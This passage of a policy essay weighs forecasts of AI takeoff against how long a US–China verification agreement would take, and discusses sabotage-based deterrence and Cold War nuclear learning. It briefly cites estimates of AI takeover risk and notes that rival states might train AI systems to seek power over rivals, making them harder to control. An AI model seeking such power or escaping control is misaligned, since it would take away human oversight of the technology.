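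Paul Christiano, who used to run AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, is somewhat less sure about 2027. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at about 10 per cent, and significantly higher if developers race without precautions. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he was influenced by METR's finding and by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

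Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. His view is informative because he has spent the past year and a half arguing that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still holds that AI is worse than humans at almost everything, but he thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because so much of it has a measurable target, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. He argues that if AI became good at that research, it could compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year. A critic objected that defining a good target is most of the work. Patel replied that suitable targets already exist, and that methods invented for one task, such as translation, have often proved useful for many others.

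### Reasons to expect longer

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts METR's finding, and in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) he says he now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research. He still doubts the conclusion others draw from the finding, that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, even if the supply of compute stays fixed. Such acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour raises total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI.

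Davidson sees strong new evidence for the part of the loop in which better AI supplies more labour. He sees less evidence that more labour raises total effort, because researchers could run short of compute for experiments. The doubling so far rules out the strictest version of that bottleneck, since progress sped up when labour increased without faster growth in compute. But a shortage could still constrain progress later. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI automates the research, even if the loop is too weak to accelerate it further. Ten years of work would then take three to five years, leaving a window several times longer than the one in *AI 2027*.

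*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that three of four measures of progress sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models' scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress without AI doing the research. This is a reason to be cautious about METR's 80 per cent, though METR's comparison period already includes the first year or so of reasoning models.

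Others put lower probabilities on the same events. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Yet the two agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 per cent matters little for policy, because either is high enough to need a plan.

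Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared predictions from the previous eighteen months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important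 open problems.

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. With the same proportional error, a one-year forecast would come true in one to three years. Lifland and colleagues judged in August that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, so a year in the scenario took thirteen to seventeen months in reality.

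Todd's scores are a reason to distrust forecasters who dismiss 2027, but they don't show that 2027 is right. Progress accelerated during the period he examined, so anyone who extended the older trend was bound to make forecasts that were too slow. That doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue. Test scores are also easier to raise than economic output. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

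### From a milestone to a window

Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until AI has some capability from the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is a better guide than these milestones to when the window for diplomacy closes. It could come well after a superhuman AI researcher appears, if governments still control the chips that the AI runs on. For some purposes, it could also come earlier. For example, Christiano thinks the leading laboratories need at least months, and possibly six to twelve, to secure their methods against theft. Until they do, a rival could steal a paused company's work and carry on.

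The start of the window is also uncertain, because it depends on when the rivals recognise the need for limits. If they did so today, and the AI Futures Project is right, they would have about a year before AI took over AI research, plus whatever time remained during takeoff. If Erdil's median forecast is right, they could wait several years and still have longer than the whole history of SALT.

### How long an agreement would take

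Oliver Guest, who defined the risk awareness moment, also estimated in 2023 how long the United States and China would need to agree on regulating AI training runs. He started from how long five groups of earlier agreements had taken and weighted each group by how relevant he thought it was.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
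| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

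Weighting the means and adding them gives 4.5 years. Guest then adjusted for how AI would differ. He expected leaders who feared a catastrophe to negotiate faster than usual, but noted that they might also stall while learning which measures worked best. He measured from the risk awareness moment instead of the start of talks, which he thought would add only months. His final estimate was four years, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight. He also thought it 70 per cent likely that the parties would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing it.

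The safeguards agreements carry only a fifth of the weight but contribute 1.9 of the 4.5 years. Without them, the average of the other four classes is 3.3 years, and it stays between 2.9 and 3.9 years however those four are weighted.

There is a good case for leaving out the safeguards agreements. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons had to agree on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guest measured the time from a country's joining the treaty until its safeguards came into force, which includes ratification and any time before talks began. Most of these countries were under no great pressure to finish. But the agreements covered inspections inside a country's own facilities, which an AI agreement may also need and SALT I did not require. If Guest had left these agreements out and made the same proportional adjustment, his forecast would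 have been about three years.

Guest gave the least weight to agreements between Washington and Moscow, although his forecast concerned two nuclear-armed rivals. He thought the United States would most likely first reach an informal understanding with its allies and then negotiate with China, so the multilateral cases were relevant. This weighting hardly affects the total, because the bilateral mean of 3.4 years is close to the average of the other agreements without safeguards.

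The starting date can matter much more than the choice of class. SALT I took thirty months from its first session to signature. Measured from Johnson's proposal of January 1964, as it would be in the multilateral classes, it took more than eight years. Guest acknowledged that measuring only formal negotiations misses earlier progress. The figures also cover only agreements that governments eventually concluded, so they don't measure how often proposals fail.

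### A worked comparison

Guest did not estimate the window, so he could not say whether four years would be soon enough. A simple model can compare the window with the time an agreement takes. Let *T* be the time from a risk awareness moment to a signed agreement, which is part of the longer time *L* that verified restraint requires. Let *W* be the window, as before, and suppose it opens at the same moment. Suppose also that *T* and *W* are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. This suits durations, which cannot be negative and are sometimes very long.

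Write *t* and *w* for the medians of *T* and *W*, and *a* and *b* for the standard deviations of their logarithms. If *T* and *W* are independent, the difference between their logarithms is also normal, with variance *a*² + *b*². The agreement comes in time whenever *T* is less than *W*, so the probability is

P(*T* < *W*) = Φ[(ln *w* − ln *t*) / √(*a*² + *b*²)],

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

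Guest's forecast has a median of *t* = 4 years and an interval from half to twice that, which corresponds to *a* = 0.42. No source gives a value for *b*. Setting it to 0.7 treats the length of the window as much less certain than that of the negotiation. With a median of two years, the window's 90 per cent interval would run from about eight months to a little over six years. In that case, ln 2 − ln 4 is −0.69, and dividing by the square root, 0.82, gives −0.85. The normal distribution has 20 per cent of its probability below that point, so the negotiation would have a 20 per cent chance of finishing within the window.

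| Median window | Agreement takes a median of 4 years | 2.5 years (as SALT I did) | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 13% | 50% |
| 2 years | 20% | 39% | 80% |
| 4 years | 50% | 72% | 96% |
| 8 years | 80% | 92% | 99% |

The estimates here assume that the window opened in November 2026 and will close when AI reaches the level each forecaster describes. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year implies a median window of about sixteen months, which gives a four-year negotiation about a 9 per cent chance of success. The AI Futures Project's range for AI that can do all white-collar work gives the same negotiation a 3 to 11 per cent chance. If negotiators can't do much better than the historical average, the fourth premise is probably true on either forecast.

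Erdil gives a substantial chance to the next two years but puts his median more than thirteen years away, so his uncertainty is far wider than a log standard deviation of 0.7. Treating his two forecasts as if they were about the same event, which is only roughly right, gives a log standard deviation of about 2.2 and about a 70 per cent chance of an agreement in time. With the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.7, the chance would be 93 per cent. Someone who expects AI to take a long time but is very unsure therefore has more reason to worry than the median alone suggests.

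Faster negotiation helps most when the window is short. Cutting the median negotiating time from four years to one raises the chance of reaching an agreement in time from 20 to 80 per cent if the median window is two years, but only from 80 to 99 per cent if it is eight. Leaving out the safeguards agreements cuts the median negotiating time only to three years, which raises the chance from 20 to 31 per cent if the median window is two years.

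The most serious omission is the chance that talks never begin. Guest put the chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously at about 40 per cent, even after officials and the public in both countries had become aware of AI's risks and with advocates pushing hard for an agreement. He multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow. Both numbers were judgements, and he had found no good data on how many proposed agreements succeed.

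If Guest is right, every figure in the table must be multiplied by 0.4. The two-year case falls from 20 to 8 per cent for a four-year negotiation, and from 80 to 32 per cent for a one-year one. No figure could exceed 40 per cent, however quickly the negotiators worked. A government with a long window could gain more by making the other side willing to talk than by speeding up the talks.

Assuming independence may also overstate the chance of reaching an agreement in time. Events that shorten the window might also frighten governments into working faster, which would make the two durations positively correlated. If the medians stay at four years for the agreement and two for the window, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms lowers the chance from 20 to 13 per cent. When the typical agreement is too slow, success depends on a quick negotiation coinciding with an unusually long window,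 and a positive correlation makes that rarer. Fear would help only if it lowered the median time to reach an agreement.

Verified restraint also requires more than a signed agreement. If inspectors need another year to get their methods working, that year must also be subtracted from the time available, unless they can do the work during negotiations. A limited agreement signed early might hold off the most dangerous projects in the meantime, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

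Finally, governments can change the length of the window, though the model treats it as outside their control. The AI Futures Project's dates and Christiano's one-in-three chance both assume that nobody slows down. A pause by the leading companies or a stable MAIM standoff would lengthen *W*. A threat of sabotage that provoked a race to finish first would shorten it.

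## Whether deterrence can hold while power is shifting fast

Threats of sabotage could lengthen or shorten the window, depending partly on how quickly power shifts from one rival to the other. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after strategic ideas, diplomacy and contact between the two militaries had developed over a long period. He writes that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

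### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some settlement both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. No court can hold a rising state to terms it will soon be strong enough to reject, so its declining rival may choose to fight while the odds are still good.

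This can happen even if both states agree about who is stronger and how the balance will change. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself.

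A simple version of his model shows how fast is too fast. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and the winner of a war would take all of it from then on. The declining state would win with probability *p* if it fought now, and with a lower probability *p*′ if it fought next year or later. War costs it *c* a year, and it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. Fighting now is worth

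(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

If the state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole benefit, worth 1. From next year the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war at the new odds, which is *p*′ − *c* a year. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(*p*′ − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

War now is the better choice when

*p* − *dp*′ > (1 − *d*)(1 + *c*).

If *d* = 0.9, *c* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.12, and the state prefers war if its later odds will be below about 0.42. It would therefore fight to prevent a drop of about eight percentage points in its odds, even though its rival is offering it everything for a year.

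The same decline may not lead to war if it is slow. If the state's odds of winning fall from 50 to 30 per cent in a single year, it fights. If they fall by four points a year for five years, the rival can keep the peace by conceding 66 per cent of the benefit in the first year and slightly less each year after, down to 50 per cent in the fifth. The state then settles for 10 per cent. Bargaining more often would not let the two sides keep the peace through a faster decline. The fastest initial decline they can manage is about 7.8 points a year with annual bargains and about 7.4 with monthly ones, because the rival can compensate the declining state only out of the current benefit. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the general rule that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the surplus left after each side gets what it could secure by fighting.

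A more destructive war has the opposite effect. Putting *c* = 2 into the formula lowers the threshold from 0.42 to about 0.22, but even that figure exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that the rival could later force the declining state down to −1.8 a year, which is worse than having none of the benefit. If the state can submit and get zero, it will never fight, because war would bring it −1.5 a year on average. With these values of *d* and *p*, no decline justifies war once *c* reaches 0.4. Similarly, in Powell's version, if states care almost as much about the future as the present, one that starts with even odds will never fight a war that destroys more than a third of what is at stake. The exception is a state that expects domination to be worse than the war.

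### Fast takeoff between nuclear powers

If a one-year takeoff took a state from even odds to no chance at all, its position would fall by 50 percentage points that year, more than six times what the example allows. Over ten years, the same loss would be five points a year, which concessions could offset. But a war between the United States and China could be nuclear, and the damage would then be far above the level at which submission becomes the better choice. Whether a fast takeoff leads to war therefore depends heavily on how bad each government thinks submission would be.

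Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would find it intolerable for a rival to reach superintelligence alone. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence. It says a country that got there alone would probably gain a decisive advantage, after which other countries could no longer punish it for breaking agreements. The essay suggests looking for substitutes for trust, such as an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Other countries would still need a way to confirm that the AI would refuse.

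*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons for and against expecting a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a state might take the same risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race would also raise the stakes in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

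Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power that much. In a 2025 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss, he argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can keep its nuclear command system off any network an attacker could reach. Delaney adds that swarms of miniature drones sent to block missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. If those warheads survived, the loser of the AI race could still destroy its rival's cities, so the winner could not dictate terms. LawAI, a research institute, also concludes that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI.

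Rendall and colleagues reply that fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack even if unfounded. This is a good reply, because a government in a crisis has to act on what it believes. Fearon's argument would prevent a war only if the weaker side found it convincing at the time. The argument also creates a problem for MAIM, because a government confident in its nuclear deterrent has less reason to attack a rival's AI project, but also less reason to threaten sabotage or demand inspections. Pressure for limits would then have to come mainly from the fear that somebody will lose control of the AI.

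### How sabotage could buy time

Sabotage is a less destructive response to decline than war, and it targets the source of the decline. If a rival's project remains vulnerable, the weaker state can stop the balance from shifting instead of relying on promises about what the rival will do once it is dominant. The rising state might even cooperate. Fearon observed that a state can have good reason to limit its new strength if doing so averts an attack, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

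They also argue that MAIM could be useful against a state determined to build superintelligence anyway, because it could delay superintelligence without having to prevent it. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its project that it could otherwise spend on research. If rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, it might choose slower ones. And if it kept hardening the project and refusing to negotiate, others would learn what it intended.

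In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that sabotage could slow the most advanced projects for a while, but they don't expect it to halt AI. Researchers can improve algorithms and chips without a huge datacentre, and these improvements will allow smaller, more scattered facilities to push past the frontier. They therefore expect a deterrence regime to be temporary. They still think it deserves further study, since even a few years would help researchers better align AI with human intentions and help societies prepare. But states locked in such a standoff might train their AI systems to seek power over rivals, which could make the systems harder to control.

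Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated the chance of a useful delay in three steps. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States reached superintelligence alone. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American AI development and set it back by at least six months. If the attacks succeeded, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which he describes as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But by his own definitions, the first two steps already produce such a delay, with a probability of 42 per cent. The 17-point difference covers cases in which China's attacks succeed and the United States does not back down, which are also the cases most likely to end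 in war.

A six-month delay would help, but not much if diplomacy moves at its usual pace. Christiano's forecast implied a median window of about sixteen months, which gave a four-year negotiation a 9 per cent chance of finishing in time. Extending that window to twenty-two months raises the chance to 17 per cent, and a two-year delay would raise it to 41 per cent. For a one-year negotiation, the six-month delay raises the chance from 64 to 77 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for a delay of "some years", so their case depends on the standoff lasting much longer than Delaney's minimum.

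### Seeing a dangerous project in time

A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, argues that the things states can most easily watch (chips, computing power and datacentres) are unreliable measures of progress. An important advance might be a better algorithm or a more efficient way to learn from data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, American officials and many AI developers said they were surprised by how much it had achieved with limited resources. Progress also happens at many laboratories and sites, which leaves intelligence agencies with fewer resources to watch each one.

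Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. The United States then sabotages an ordinary project and risks retaliation. Alternatively, it might overlook a new model architecture and discover too late that China has superintelligence. A fast takeoff makes both errors more likely because it leaves less time to gather evidence, and a government that fears permanent domination may decide that waiting is the greater risk. Spying adds to the problem because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

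Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could cause escalation, but they blame the race for superintelligence, not MAIM. States would spy on one another and consider attacks even if no one had proposed a deterrence regime. Agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least make mistakes less likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that states could make the regime more stable by increasing visibility and their capacity for sabotage, though it describes that stability as very uncertain. These answers support MAIM as an improvement on an unregulated race, but they don't show that it would last, since states would still have difficulty seeing what their rivals were doing.

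Outsiders have already found recent progress hard to judge. METR had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and still could not publish most of its best evidence. A foreign intelligence service would not have to wait for a published report, but it would probably see less than METR did. However, Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. That helps deterrence for now by letting rivals see more, but it also makes theft easier.

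Arnold also worries about a pre-emptive spiral in which each side strikes because it expects the other to strike first. In Fearon's analysis, no settlement can hold if striking first instead of second improves a state's odds of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He thought this condition was rare in practice, and found no leaders reasoning that way even in July 1914. It may be rarer still for sabotage. A reader defending MAIM in the comments on an essay by two of its critics pointed out that wrecking a rival's AI project doesn't generally stop the rival from wrecking yours. Striking first would therefore not make a state safer unless it could also disable the hackers and missiles that threatened its own datacentres.

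### Racing despite the danger

Nuclear deterrence works because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that AI offers no comparable reason to wait. In its model, two states each choose when to deploy a powerful AI. The first to deploy wins nearly everything if the AI behaves as intended, but if it doesn't, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

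Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment, *D* the cost of the catastrophe to each state, and *π* the probability that the AI is safe. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, regardless of *D*. But deployment is worth its risks only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". For example, let *π* be 0.5, *I* be 10 and *D* be 100. Each state will race if the prize is worth more than 20, although deployment has a negative expected value until the prize is worth 120. Doubling *D* raises the second threshold to 220 and leaves the first at 20.

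Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike avoids the catastrophe altogether. With the same numbers, it would not strike unless victory were worth more than 120, and that threshold would rise with the harm from war. Much of the contrast comes from Tan's assumption that when one state holds back, the other does too in the nuclear case but deploys in the AI case. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that his model describes a race already under way. For the period before a race begins, he cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

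Which model fits better depends on whether the race has started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that it had not, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A race between private companies might still produce Tan's result without any government choosing it.

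States in Tan's model can only wait or deploy, so it leaves out the sabotage that MAIM relies on. The threat of sabotage would impose a loss only on the state that tries to deploy first, so the loss would not cancel out. In the example, an expected loss of 50 would raise the value at which states race from 20 to 120, which is also the value at which deployment starts to be worth its risks. Tan finds that a large enough private liability for unsafe deployment would close the suicide region. His model is therefore a strong argument against relying on shared fear of catastrophe, but it doesn't refute MAIM. MAIM does require sabotage to be likely and damaging enough to produce that private loss.

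### Whether sabotage would work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that deterrence by sabotage would hold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and retaliation is almost certain to do enormous damage. AI progress is gradual, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to provoke an attack. An attack might also fail, because the target could rebuild a datacentre, move its training run elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Governments regard AI training as a normal commercial activity and missile strikes on datacentres as an outrage, and those attitudes would have to change before the threat of a strike seemed real.

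Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism applies the standards of a different kind of deterrence to MAIM. A state that relies on sabotage doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. It also doesn't need to reveal who carried out the sabotage, since a developer may hold back from fear of any attack. An exact red line is unnecessary too. American officials have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said precisely what would provoke this, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Attitudes can also change, as they did toward mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

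The power grid example also supports the critics. Wildeford and Delaney use the same American threat, from the 2018 nuclear posture review, to argue that China might be too frightened to sabotage American AI. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects power stations, it might protect datacentres too. The United States could then keep developing AI behind its nuclear deterrent, and China would have to decide whether stopping it was worth the risk. China could more easily get away with small, deniable cyberattacks, but these would delay American AI less.

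Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop when the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would escalate to harsher measures, and that no state would persist once it expected this. If so, much of the deterrent effect comes from the danger of a wider conflict, and MAIM is closer to ordinary nuclear deterrence than the idea of quiet sabotage suggests.

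That danger grows as projects become better protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developers could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix security flaws, making cyberattacks and covert sabotage less effective. If those options disappeared, only missiles would remain. A state might then fire on a datacentre because it wrongly believed a forbidden training run was under way there. Deterrence also requires leaders on both sides to understand the arrangement, because one who didn't realise that a project would provoke an attack could start a war by accident. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not say whether this risk is greater than that of nuclear escalation in an unrestrained race.

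Protecting AI projects against sabotage could also use up the time deterrence is supposed to provide. A developer that fears attack has reason to bury its datacentres, scatter its chips and conceal its progress, which would make a later agreement harder to check. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discourage such hardening with threats of their own. The reader who defended MAIM granted that hidden projects and unreliable sabotage would eventually become problems, and suggested that states could agree to keep their computing power concentrated and exposed. Such an agreement would already be a form of verified restraint. Delaney also thinks a MAIM regime could last for years only with sound verification, because a state that can't confirm its rival's compliance is under pressure to break out first. Deterrence may therefore provide some months of delay on its own, but the longer delay its defenders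 hope for would require at least basic inspection methods near the start.

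## How governments learned about nuclear danger and could learn about AI risk

Governments rarely accept inspections or limits until their leaders believe that an unrestrained race endangers their own country. American and Soviet leaders took years to believe this about nuclear weapons. If American and Chinese leaders take as long with AI, even a fast negotiation may start too late.

### What counts as learning

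The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) distinguished simple learning from complex learning in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*. In simple learning, a government finds a better way to pursue a goal it already has, as when a defence ministry puts its missiles in silos after realising how easily an enemy could destroy them. In complex learning, the government changes its goals, often because it has discovered that they conflict. For example, a leader might conclude that frightening the enemy makes his own country less safe.

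Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, counts mistaken lessons as learning because they can also change policy. Many lessons, right or wrong, never affect policy. Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, sets out Levy's account of how some do. Experience first changes what leaders believe, and they then consider a new policy. To adopt it, they have to overcome its opponents, and they need institutions that will support it and carry it out.

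Governments can also lose what they have learned. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower brought leading scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Some of its members became the government's best-informed critics of missile defence. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973.

### How arms control ideas reached Moscow

Leaders could not learn that a missile defence might make them less safe until somebody worked out why. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits a network of American scientists and strategists with doing so. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so officials depended on theories and models, and the people who built them gained unusual influence.

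Jerome Wiesner, an engineer, directed the staff of a 1957 study of American defences. He came away convinced that the United States could not protect its people in a global nuclear war as long as the Soviets tried to match its military effort. He later became President Kennedy's science adviser. The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control in 1960, and the book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. Most senior officers thought the new theories of arms control odd, because they seemed to imply that the United States should leave Soviet missiles untargeted and its own cities undefended.

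Scientists carried the ideas to Moscow. In early 1964, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between researchers from both blocs. A smaller Soviet-American group began meeting in 1965 and continued for ten years. In early 1967, Gromyko made a statement describing how offence and defence drive each other, which suggests that the argument had reached Moscow by then. Adler treats the ABM Treaty as the end point of the argument's spread.

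The treaty is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Adler lists other reasons for the Soviets to sign: they thought the Americans were ahead in technology, they wanted to lock in parity, and they hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. A Soviet leader who still believed in missile defence could have signed for any of these reasons. We therefore can't work backwards through Levy's four steps and infer a new belief from a new policy.

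Officials' arguments with one another are better evidence. In 1965 the Soviet general Nikolai Talensky called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve political ends. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory in advance would weaken the army's will to fight. The exchange, which Nye quotes, suggests that some Soviet officers, but not all, had changed their minds.

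### What leaders learned, and when

Some lessons led to joint action within a few years, and others took decades.

| Lesson | When leaders or experts began to learn it | Joint US–Soviet step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can win a thermonuclear war | 1953–55 | Reagan–Gorbachev statement, November 1985 | About 30 years |
| Fallout from tests harms bystanders | March 1954 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
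| Accidents and false alarms could start a war | Late 1950s | Hotline agreement, June 1963 | About 5 years |
| Missile defences can feed an arms race | 1960–61 | ABM Treaty, May 1972 | About 11 years |

These gaps overstate how long the learning took because they include time spent on negotiation and unrelated quarrels. The first gap is especially misleading because, as Nye (2011) points out in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, the taboo on nuclear war was well established before Reagan and Gorbachev put it into words. He also writes that more than two decades passed before shared beliefs led to formal cooperation. That fits the missile agreements but not the test ban or the hotline, which both came eighteen years after Hiroshima.

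Individual leaders could learn quickly. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he became head of the Soviet Communist Party in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he decided that his country could never use them. Winston Churchill independently reached a similar conclusion, saying in 1955 that the hydrogen bomb, unlike the atomic bomb, had revolutionised the foundation of human affairs.

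The danger of fallout became public by accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's 23 crew died that September. Nye argues that the test ban that eventually followed was relatively easy to agree on because each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests and because it was largely an environmental treaty.

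A president's forces did not automatically learn what he had learned. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded America's nuclear bombers, told a civilian investigator that if he saw the Soviets massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. When the investigator objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his policy. Three years later his former command drew up a war plan that would have dropped a total of 2,164 megatons on the Soviet Union and China, on the theory that the two formed a single bloc.

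Americans learned early that seeking nuclear superiority was futile, but they later partly forgot this. In 1946 Bernard Brodie and his colleagues argued in *The Absolute Weapon* that having more bombs than the enemy would not guarantee a strategic advantage. The hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile then made people fear that a small arsenal might not survive an attack. In 1979, when the United States had tens of thousands of warheads, Henry Kissinger still predicted that American nuclear weakness would make the Soviets take far greater risks, but Nye says the opposite happened.

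Washington also learned the wrong lesson about civilian nuclear power. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme promoted reactors abroad, partly to keep public opposition from discrediting nuclear weapons. The programme created a lobby for nuclear exports that helped India obtain the material for its 1974 nuclear explosion. At home, the agencies Congress set up to control the technology came to care more about promoting it.

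Complex learning came late on the Soviet side. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, Khrushchev often described peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism, and Brezhnev demanded security equal to America's. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, thirteen years after SALT I, argued instead that security between the superpowers had to be mutual. Stein's *Political learning by doing* attributes Gorbachev's change of view to trial and error after earlier policies had failed.

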